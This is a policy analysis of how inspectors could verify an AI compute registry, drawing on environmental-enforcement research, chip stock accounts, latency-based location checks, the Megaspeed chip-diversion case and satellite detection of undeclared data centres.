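The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces punitive fines for firms that find their own violations, disclose them promptly and correct them. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared these self-disclosed violations with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically relatively minor, and were more likely to concern reporting failures and less likely to concern emissions.

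This is more encouraging for a registry than for the EPA, because outdated entries are reporting failures. A similar policy might well persuade Brackwater to correct an entry about chips that have moved, but it probably would not persuade Pinder Labs to admit a forbidden training run.

The discount has to depend on when the operator comes forward. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, an operator with a 10 percent chance of being caught should get 90 percent off the fine. If a satellite image raises that chance to 60 percent, the discount should fall to 40 percent. An operator that could get the full discount at any time would wait until inspectors were on their way. If corrections never carried a fine, it would have little reason to file on time.

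Very high fines for a violation can also discourage firms from reporting and correcting it. Heyes describes a model by Livernois and McKenna in which a firm's pollution-control machine has come unplugged, and the firm must plug it back in if it reports the problem. When the fine for an unplugged machine is too high, firms don't report it and more machines stay off. A registry could set a small fine for a late update and a much larger one for hiding a change, so that an operator that has missed a deadline still gains by reporting.

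### Lighter inspection for accurate reporters

Firms often obey environmental rules even though the likely fines are tiny. Heyes reports that Connecticut officials recorded 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases, averaging $221 each. To explain why firms comply anyway, the economist Winston Harrington proposed in 1988 that a regulator can put firms with a good record in a lenient group and firms it has caught breaking the rules in a strict one, so that firms in the strict group comply partly to get out of it.

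Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested this idea on 114 students in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. The students played firms and decided in each round whether to comply. The amounts are in the experiment's own currency.

| | Lenient group | Strict group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of inspection | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
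| After an inspection finds a violation | Move to the strict group | Stay |
| After an inspection finds compliance | Stay | 10% or 90% chance of moving to the lenient group |

In one version, complying cost 200 per round, while a violation in the strict group cost only 150 on average, so a player who considered only one round would violate. But each round had a 90 percent chance of leading to another, which made complying worthwhile when the chance of release from the strict group was also 90 percent. By Cason and Gangadharan's formulas, a player in the strict group who complied until release and then violated would lose about 877 over the rest of the game, compared with 1,500 for one who always violated. When the chance of release was only 10 percent, complying until release cost about 1,737, so always violating cost less.

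Students with the 90 percent chance of release complied 63 percent of the time in the strict group and 11 percent in the lenient one. The theory predicted 100 percent and zero, so they responded to the incentive less sharply than expected.

The low compliance rate in the lenient group is a serious problem for a compute registry. Players who had earned lighter inspection used it to cheat, as the theory predicted. A regulator might accept this for late paperwork if overall compliance improved, but a single forbidden training run could do great harm. An inspectorate could instead reward accurate operators with fewer paperwork checks but keep the same chance of inspecting their workloads.

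*Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) also shows that Harrington's result depends on all firms being alike and on the regulator knowing their compliance costs. The result may not hold when those costs are uncertain. A compute inspectorate would rarely know how much a developer stood to gain from a forbidden model, and the gain would vary a lot between developers.

Under the scheme in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen 2001), regulators move firms into the strict group at random and release them only after an inspection finds them compliant. The scheme needs less inspection than Harrington's rule, and a good record doesn't guarantee lenient treatment. But in the version that Cason and Gangadharan describe, inspectors never visit the lenient group, so Pinder Labs could finish a sixty-day run while in that group,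 before the next random move.

### Why some operators declare too much

An operator may also report more capacity than it has. A developer that expects electricity to be scarce can ask the grid company for twice what it needs now and keep the rest for later. A large figure may impress investors or attract tenants. If a government allocates chips according to declared need, an operator could exaggerate its plans and resell the extra chips.

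In Texas, new data centres drew only about half of the power their developers had requested. The gap doesn't show how many developers exaggerated, since some may have expected to fill their halls sooner. A registry can reduce confusion between plans and existing capacity by recording installed chips, contracted power and planned capacity in separate fields.

Inspections make exaggeration riskier. If Brackwater declared 20,000 chips and had 16,000, inspectors would look for 4,000 chips that never existed, and Brackwater would have to prove that it had not sold them. The higher count would also make a visit more likely if the inspectorate favoured large sites. Operators have more to gain from overstating in records that only planners and investors use.

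### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Some proposals rely on accredited private auditors to check declarations. Duflo and colleagues tested how well such auditors work when the companies they check choose and pay them. They studied Gujarat, where since 1996 the most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times and measures their air and water pollution.

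Under the system's rules, auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licences for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At the lower price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment ran for two years with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers randomly chose about half of the 473 plants for a reformed system and left the others under the old one. The reform had four parts:

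- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

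Under the old system, 29 percent of the readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution standard. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, presumably because they looked believable and attracted little attention. The reform cut the rate of false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

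The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in the readings, with the largest drops at the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants had the most to lose from an honest report.

A compute registry should therefore not let operators choose and pay their own auditors. Operators could pay a standard fee into a common fund, and the inspectorate could assign auditors by lot and repeat some of their checks. The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group received the whole package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. Higher pay alone would not stop a plant from paying the auditor extra on the side, and repeat checks would be a weak incentive if auditors still gained customers by being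 lenient.

Repeat checks may be easier for chips than for pollution, which varies from day to day. A chip with a given serial number is either in the hall or not, but it may have been moved legitimately before a second auditor checks ten days later, so that auditor would need the transfer records. Rechecking a declared workload would be harder, because the job may have ended.

The reform did not clearly make plants more likely to file an audit. In the second year, 70 percent of the plants in the reformed system submitted one, compared with 64 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Independent auditors can make a registry's entries more accurate, but they do little about operators that never file.

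### Penalties in AI reporting laws

Maximum fines differ greatly between current laws. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. This covers missing notifications and false or incomplete answers to the Commission's requests for information. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

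New York's revenue threshold is $500 million. For a company with that revenue, a 10 percent chance of a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $100,000, or 0.02 percent of a year's revenue. The fine alone would hardly change the company's decision. Some companies would report honestly anyway. Heyes cites evidence that firms file some truthful reports even when lying would benefit them, and a theory that heavier coercion can make them less willing to do so.

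US export law can be much harsher. Its civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction, so a violation involving Quarry Road's $500 million of chips could in principle cost $1 billion. Deliberate violations can also lead to prison.

No authority appears to have publicly announced a fine for a late or false declaration under the new AI reporting duties. This is weak evidence of how strictly officials will enforce them, because the Commission has been able to fine model developers only since August 2026 and the RAISE Act is not yet in force.

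A large fine also works only if the company can pay it. Heyes describes US corporations that put their environmentally riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets, so that regulators could not collect penalties from the parent. A data-centre group could do the same by setting up a separate company for each hall and leasing the chips from another firm. To prevent this, a registry law could make the parent liable for its subsidiaries' declarations, or require a deposit before a hall opens.

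## How can inspectors check that declared chips are where the registry says?

A regulator can fine an operator for a false entry only after someone has shown that it is false. Inspectors can start with paperwork, which costs least, then check the chips and the power meter remotely, and visit the site only if doubts remain. Some companies have tried to mislead inspectors, so every check should draw on evidence from more than one source.

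### Balancing the stock account

A stock account for chips works like the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material. The last verified count, plus arrivals, minus departures and destroyed chips, should equal the number the operator has now. Here is an invented example for one quarter.

| Item | Chips | Evidence from someone other than the operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening stock | 20,000 | The inspectors' previous count |
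| Arrivals | + 4,000 | The seller's transfer report |
| Departures | − 1,500 | The report from the buyer or the receiving site |
| Destroyed | − 200 | The recycling firm's certificates |
| Expected now | 22,300 | |

If inspectors count 22,500 chips, the 200 reported destroyed may still be in a storeroom. If they count 22,100, part of a delivery may still be in transit. Chips, unlike uranium, can be counted exactly, so an operator should be able to account for each one.

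The total will still match the registry if 250 registered chips have left without a report and 250 unregistered ones have arrived, so inspectors should also check chips by serial number. They take the old list, add the chips reported as arriving, cross out those reported as leaving or sent for destruction, and look for the 22,300 that remain.

This method doesn't reveal chips that never entered the account. Suppose the seller delivered 4,600 chips, but 600 went straight to a warehouse and the operator recorded only 4,000. The account would still balance at 22,300. Inspectors would find the other 600 only by comparing the operator's recorded arrivals with the seller's deliveries.

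Inspectors can compare the registry with chip makers' sales records, but those records may not identify the final owner. Nvidia sells many of its chips through companies that build them into servers, and those servers can be resold. In one Singapore case, prosecutors say two companies bought 917 servers from a third in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. To trace those servers, an inspector would need records from every seller in the chain.

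Serial numbers can also help trace a machine that turns up somewhere unexpected. Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* reports that in late 2026 Bloomberg found a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips listed as security for a loan to a Shanghai company. US rules require a licence to send such racks to China. Bloomberg entered the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and traced it to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker.

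Gigabyte then searched its records and found that it had shipped the equipment to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to Astera's *Gigabyte выяснила происхождение обнаруженных в Китае серверов Nvidia*. It had not established how the servers could have reached China. Inspectors would have needed a registry of transfers to trace the servers from that customer to the apparent end point in the loan documents.

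### Checking from a distance

#### Signal delay

Inspectors can estimate a chip's location from the time it takes to answer a message. They need a landmark, which is a trusted server at a known address. The landmark sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the signed answer goes back. The signature identifies the chip. If the round trip takes *t* seconds, then

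distance from the landmark ≤ c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. No signal can travel faster than that, and the division by two allows for the journey out and back.

If a chip responds to a landmark in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it can be at most 750 kilometres away. A circle of that radius covers peninsular Malaysia but no part of China. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 25 milliseconds to respond.

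The true distance is usually much shorter than the limit because light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its full speed, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign its response. Even over a perfectly straight fibre, a chip in Kuala Lumpur would take at least 3.1 milliseconds to respond to a signal from Singapore, about 310 kilometres away, and inspectors could conclude only that it was within 465 kilometres of Singapore. With landmarks in several cities, they can draw a circle around each, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

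Every extra millisecond of delay adds 150 kilometres to the radius, whatever the cause, so inspectors should repeat the test many times and use the fastest answer. A slow answer fails to confirm the chip's location, but it is not evidence that the chip has moved, because the network may be busy.

This precision is enough to confirm a region and sometimes a country, but not a building. If Quarry Road and site 0522 were 50 kilometres apart, moving a chip between them would change the round trip by about half a millisecond, which network traffic could easily obscure. Signal delay also could not show whether a chip was in Singapore or in the Malaysian state of Johor, which has many data centres, because only a narrow strait separates the two.

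Avellar and Grunewald think this kind of check could run at relatively low cost, because it uses functions chips already have for proving their identity. They also note that it gives little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse, since a chip has to be switched on and connected to respond.

Location also doesn't determine who may use a chip. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company will use them in another country. A chip in Malaysia could pass every location test and still be held by a customer that the US government had not approved.

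Network addresses are a weaker guide to a chip's location than signal delay. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found monitoring software that exposed the models and unique identifiers of thousands of GPUs on the open internet, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Lava linked 4,724 of them to network addresses in China, including 32 of Nvidia's advanced B300s. It warned that these addresses do not prove where the GPUs are, since traffic can pass through China while the hardware is elsewhere, and that the finding did not establish any violation of export rules.

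If the same software can list every chip's model and identifier for strangers, it can do so for an inspectorate over a secure connection, and operators would not have to type serial numbers into the registry by hand.

#### Live video

In a video walk-through, an employee carries a camera through the hall while the inspector gives directions from an office. The inspector might ask to see the entrance, then a particular rack, then the serial number on one server. The inspector should choose the servers during the call, so the operator does not know in advance which ones to show.

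Avellar and Grunewald consider video cheaper than a visit but less trustworthy. Inspectors could make it more useful by combining it with a delay test. The camera would show the server in its rack while a chip inside responded to a signal from a landmark. Within a few minutes, the inspector could see the room, identify the chip and calculate the chip's maximum distance from the landmark.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest running delay tests in the background and following up anomalies with a video call or a visit. An inspectorate would still need some random visits to sites that pass every remote test.

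#### Electricity records

Inspectors can use power records to calculate the maximum number of chips that could have been running at full load at the same time. At full load, each H100 at Quarry Road accounts for about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the other computing equipment. If the reading for that equipment never rose above 12 megawatts, at most about 8,300 chips could have been running at full load at once, which would cast doubt on the declared training run on all 16,000.

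Idle chips could also explain the low reading. If an idle server draws a quarter as much power as a busy one, a hall with all 16,000 chips in place would draw 12 megawatts with about 5,700 busy and 10,300 idle. In Lava's worldwide sample of more than 12,000 GPUs, nearly 60 percent were idle, although the firm says its snapshot does not represent the industry.

An inspector also has to know what kind of chip is drawing the power. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips needs over 100 kilowatts, so 23 megawatts could supply at most about 230 such racks, or 16,500 chips. That is close to the declared number at Quarry Road, but each of the newer chips is more than twice as fast as an H100. If Tern Leasing replaced its H100 servers with the newer ones, the hall's computing capacity could more than double with hardly any change in metered power.

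The electricity supplier's meter usually covers the whole site, including cooling, so inspectors need a separate meter for the computing equipment or a reliable estimate of how much power everything else uses. With either one, power records are a good way to flag possible discrepancies with the registry.

### Counting chips on site

Inspectors can start by physically counting the servers. Quarry Road's 16,000 chips sit in 2,000 servers, which one person could count in under six hours at ten seconds per server. Inspectors would then open a few servers, or have them list their chips on a screen, to confirm that each holds eight. They would also pick serial numbers at random from the registry and look for them on site.

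Inspectors need to count the chips in the storeroom, on the repair bench and in any crates at the loading dock, as well as those in the hall. The counts should all reflect the same moment, because a server moved from the hall to the repair bench during the day could otherwise be counted twice or missed. A freeze on movements, like the one in New START, would prevent these errors.

After the count, inspectors can use seals and cameras so that they don't have to recount every chip on the next visit. A seal is a numbered tag or wire that nobody can remove without leaving a trace. If inspectors seal 1,000 spare chips in crates, next time they can check the seals and perhaps open one or two crates instead of reading 1,000 serial numbers.

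Seals are less practical on working racks because staff have to open the racks for repairs. At the replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, Quarry Road would replace 72 chips a year, so staff would have to break a seal more than once a week. Cameras at the exits suit a working hall better, because inspectors can compare the equipment leaving the building with the departures in the stock account, and the operator can carry on with repairs.

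### Does a declared training run fit the hardware?

Once inspectors trust the chip count, they can use it to test the declared size of a training run:

size of run = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Ten thousand of them running at 40 percent utilisation for 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds, would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP.

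An inspector would calculate utilisation from the declared size. If the result is far outside the usual range of roughly 30 to 50 percent, something in the declaration needs explaining.

| Declared size of the run | Utilisation, if 16-bit | Utilisation, if 8-bit | What the inspector might ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 12% | 6% | What else were the chips doing? |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 39% | 20% | Nothing further, if the run was 16-bit |
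| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 78% | 39% | Did the run use 8-bit arithmetic? |
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 117% | 59% | Were there more chips, or faster ones? |

A registry should record the number format alongside the FLOP, because an H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Pinder Labs' run at Quarry Road came to 30 percent of the 8-bit peak, which is believable. If the company had said it trained in 16-bit arithmetic, the same run would have needed 61 percent of the 16-bit peak, which is higher than most large runs achieve.

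Inspectors can also compare a site's metered electricity use with what the declared chips would use. Ten thousand H100s and their other computing equipment, running at full power for 30 days, would use about 10.5 gigawatt-hours. If the meter recorded only half as much, the chips can't all have been running near full power for the whole month.

These tests are too coarse to detect a small forbidden run beside a large permitted one. In the example, each percentage point of utilisation equals about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP. An inspector would accept either 40 or 50 percent, a difference of 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than twice what the draft agreement on superintelligence would allow for an entire training run. Inspectors would have to examine the training records, or have part of the work repeated, to learn what those operations were used for.

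### US checks on exported chips

The closest existing practice is the US end-use check. An official visits a foreign company, before the Bureau of Industry and Security decides on a licence or after the goods arrive, to see whether the recipient and the goods match what the exporter declared. The bureau does not appear to publish how many of these checks concern AI chips, how many officials carry them out, how it chooses the sites or how often the chips are missing, so people outside the government cannot tell how well the checks work or compare them with the chemical inspectorate's published results.

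In a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, Avellar and Grunewald found that as of July 2026 the bureau was struggling to carry out its existing checks, largely because of a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration had asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not fully close the gap in capacity.

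They therefore looked for methods that the government could introduce within about a year without hiring many more officials. The bureau could do some checks itself and require exporters to do others as a condition of sale. It could also accredit independent auditors, as a separate IAPS report by Aarne and Grunewald proposes, but no accreditation system exists yet.

Using auditors would expand the inspection staff quickly, but the experiment in Gujarat suggests that they would report more honestly if the bureau assigned them and a common fund paid them. Exporters have an even clearer conflict of interest, because they could lose a customer if a chip is missing. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check that smugglers can sometimes evade can still be useful, as long as it makes smuggling more expensive. They add that somebody still has to investigate anomalies and act on confirmed violations.

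#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill that Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a location-verification mechanism in advanced chips before their export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. The committee adopted a substitute text, so the details may differ from the original version, which AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) reproduces.

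The bill's supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. The Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that the Senate's version would probably include it, and Mondaq (2026) confirms that a companion text went in. In late November, Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reported that several unnamed export-control bills were still heading for the year-end defence legislation, so the Chip Security Act did not yet appear to be law.

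The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, argues that the bureau must now choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and generous exports, which allow more chips to be diverted. It says location checks would let the bureau approve more sales and concentrate its investigators on suspicious cases. The argument is strongest for chips smuggled far away, since a rack in Shanghai could not respond to a Singapore landmark quickly enough. It is weaker for chips that stay in Malaysia and serve a forbidden customer remotely.

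Nvidia disputes that there is much smuggling. Responding to Lava's findings, a spokesperson called the diversion in recent court cases "a drop in the bucket" beside China's own computing capacity, The Vanguard USA reports. But court cases include only the smuggling that investigators have discovered, so they aren't a reliable measure of the total. Location checks on a large sample of exported chips would give a better estimate.

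### What official checks on Megaspeed established

The investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows how hard it is to account for chips without a registry. US investigators suspect that Nvidia chips the company bought may have gone to China, or that Chinese companies used them remotely. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The US Commerce and Justice departments disclosed no charges when they described their investigation in mid-November 2026, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*.

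The departments' statement gives a rare account of how the bureau comes to visit a site, in this case because of a specific suspicion rather than a random draw or a routine check. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June its officials made an end-use check with Singaporean police and interviewed Megaspeed's then chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead.

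The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026) dates the check to 24 June 2025 and quotes Singapore's home affairs ministry, which called it a post-shipment verification. It apparently took place in Singapore. But the servers that Singapore's police were investigating had only passed through the country on their way to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then left Malaysia for another country. A visit to Megaspeed's premises in Singapore could hardly have shown that. The US government has not published what its officials counted.

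#### Nvidia's tally

Nvidia itself visited 12 data centres with eight owners in three countries, and said in November 2025 that everything was in its place. Bloomberg then compared Nvidia's tally with trade records and found it 50,000 chips too low, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. That is three times the number of chips at Quarry Road. Nvidia replied that it had since found the missing hardware in other Megaspeed warehouses, but would not say how many chips were there.

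Two of the eight data-centre owners also told Bloomberg that they did not have Megaspeed's hardware. The chips may still have been there, since a landlord may not know whose servers a tenant has brought in. But the owners' account conflicted with the tenant's or supplier's, and a public authority would have to visit to find out which was right. Megaspeed's largest landlord has since dropped it as a tenant, so a visit there now would reveal little about what was there in 2025.

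The US departments say Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. But Hindustan Times, citing Malaysian trade records, reports that the company imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, that November. The chips may have come through server makers or from earlier orders. Either way, an inspector who had counted Megaspeed's chips in June would have needed to count them again by the end of the year.

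#### Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia

In December 2025 Megaspeed said that inspections by the US bureau, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*. CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* reports that the ministry later rejected that interpretation, saying it had "never cleared" Megaspeed or its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, and that its visits were part of its ordinary monitoring of data centres.

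Malaysia could not simply look up whether any of Speedmatrix's chips had left the country, because it requires no permit to import AI chips and has required one to export high-performance US chips only since July 2025. The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* describes how the ministry began working with customs officials in November 2026 to find out. A stock account would record any departures, but officials were trying to establish them a year or more after the chips arrived.

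Singapore's police decided in February 2026 that they had too little evidence to show that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence over possibly inaccurate declarations about the servers. Berita Harian's *MHA* reports the home affairs ministry's explanation that the United States and other countries had supplied only limited information. Singapore had asked for American help in July 2025 to get the server maker Supermicro to cooperate, and had repeated the request since September. Its investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

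In early 2026, Indonesian police searched the premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request. A senior official, speaking anonymously, said they found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, and no GPUs (Soeriaatmadja, 2026, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*). The official also alleged that much of Megaspeed's hardware had passed through Indonesia to China, but the police have not confirmed either account. An empty site is consistent with either smuggling or a project that had not started.

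Soeriaatmadja went to the subsidiary's listed address, an office floor in Jakarta, but the subsidiary was not on the building's tenant list. A receptionist said it worked from another company's office. The subsidiary also rented space in an industrial estate outside the city. An inspector with only the corporate register would have started at the listed address.

On 23 November 2026 the US government put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies on the Entity List, which bars them from receiving advanced chips without a licence. Gulf News quotes the government's reason, a "significant risk" that the companies could divert such products. The government could make that judgement without proving where any particular chip had gone. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell had complained a week earlier that the Commerce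 Department had delayed restrictions despite repeated warnings.

By then, several governments and Nvidia had made visits or searches, but none had published a full count of Megaspeed's chips. Megaspeed has now hired a US law firm to make an inventory. Tom's Hardware notes that the company has not disclosed how many GPUs it owns or which models. Because Megaspeed is paying for the count, the inventory would be most convincing if officials could check its serial numbers against the server makers' delivery records and then inspect some chips of their own choosing.

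## How can sites missing from the registry be found?

An inspector who visits Quarry Road can check its entry, but won't learn whether a data centre a few streets away is missing from the registry. Even if inspectors visited all 180 sites on a list and found no errors, there could still be five unlisted sites, or five hundred. To measure completeness, inspectors have to identify data centres from another source, such as satellite images or electricity records, and look each one up in the registry. If nine in ten are registered, the registry is probably about 90 percent complete for sites of that kind.

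Inspectors can check a whole country's registry by taking the number of chips delivered there, subtracting those exported or destroyed, and comparing the result with the number registered. A shortfall in the registry would show how many chips are missing from it, but not whether they are in one data hall or many.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, treats the search for undeclared clusters as a separate task from checking declared ones. The search covers clusters hidden inside known data centres and clusters in buildings of their own. A violator needs to beat only one kind of check and will choose the easiest. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of violations at declared sites but only 20 percent at hidden ones, a well-informed violator will use a hidden site, and inspectors will have about a 20 percent chance of catching it.

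### How much outsiders have found

Epoch AI's search for data centres is the best public test of what outsiders can find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had located the facilities holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 3 million. The 3 million is a rough figure because the 15 percent was a share of computing capacity rather than of chips. The percentage dates from November 2025, according to a passage from Epoch AI's website quoted on Poliverso.

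The share has since tripled. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts it at 44 percent across 86 sites in September 2026, and the estimate for 3 December was 46 percent. At the end of November, Epoch AI counted 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment, though another of its pages lists 96. This fast rise suggests the early figure was low mainly because the researchers had only begun to look.

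Not all of the missing 54 percent is hidden. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, and most of its sites are in the United States. But its researchers often start from a news report or a company announcement, which inspectors looking for a secret site would lack. For example, the researchers read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, found large buildings there, and recognised the design from an Amazon site in Indiana.

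#### Owners without addresses

Koopmanschap and Barten also report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78 percent, to the company that owns them. Epoch AI did this by estimating each large company's share of Nvidia's sales from Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending, not by following individual chips to a building. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the figures don't show which country the chips are in.

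An inspectorate can still use the estimates to decide which companies to ask. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. An inspectorate could ask these five for the addresses of all their halls and compare the chips each company has declared with its estimated purchases. It would have to allow for chips not yet installed, since installation can come weeks or months after delivery.

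Of the other 4.5 million chips, about 1.1 million are attributed to China and 3.4 million belong to smaller cloud companies, research laboratories and other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace many of these too, which would leave something like a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

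That limit is not very reassuring, because a million H100s running at half their peak 8-bit rate could match the computation in Grok 4's training run in about six days. The limit also leaves out chips that known companies own but keep somewhere secret, or have resold without telling anyone. Epoch AI estimates smuggling into China separately and excludes it from its main figures for Chinese owners.

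### What satellite images can show

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably detect a data centre above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, unless someone has deliberately hidden it. Below that size, a data centre's cooling equipment looks increasingly like that of ordinary buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Likely cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
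| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Small outdoor condensers | Ordinary commercial buildings |

A hall of about 2,000 square metres can hold 10,000 H100-equivalents. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its condensers could be mistaken for those of an ordinary shop.

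#### Clymer's test

The 10-megawatt figure comes largely from one test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that distinguishes data centres from other buildings in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

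Four small sites are too few to establish where detection begins to fail. None was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range, or lower with better images. The perfect score on large sites is also hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many there were. If there were 30, for example, the true miss rate could still be nearly 10 percent. They acknowledge that the limit rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

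False alarms matter as much as misses. Suppose a program scans 100,000 industrial buildings, of which 50 are undeclared data centres. It flags all 50, but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Only one in 21 of the roughly 1,050 flagged buildings is an undeclared data centre. Inspectors could therefore use the results as leads to investigate, but not to decide which sites to raid, even though the program is right about 99 percent of the buildings it scans.

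An inspectorate would also need its own image analysts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI has published its general method but not detailed instructions for analysing the images.

#### Deliberate concealment

These limits all assume that nobody has tried to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can fully rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one of 100,000 would be difficult.

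Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that building data centres under the sea is a comparatively unlikely way to evade a treaty, because an underground site or a disguised building on land would be more practical. They don't rule it out, however, and recommend that governments prepare to monitor for it.

### Heat, electricity and paperwork

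Infrared cameras detect heat, which a data centre has to release even if its equipment is out of sight. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed sites. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell whether a known site is running. Drones can get much closer than satellites, but they need a government's permission to enter its airspace, and a government that is hiding a data centre probably won't give it.

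Electricity records can also help find missing sites, because a data centre's power use stays fairly steady while most commercial buildings use much more by day than by night. An electricity company could search its records for large, steady customers and compare their addresses with the registry. This finds large loads easily, but many of them belong to other kinds of site. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, and smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night.

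Small sites are much harder to pick out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 100 kilowatts, compared with 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smaller data centres. An operator with its own power plant may not appear in the electricity company's records.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that inspectors could visit every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody has turned one into a data centre. That seems feasible because smelters are few, large and well known, but there are too many supermarkets for inspectors to visit them all.

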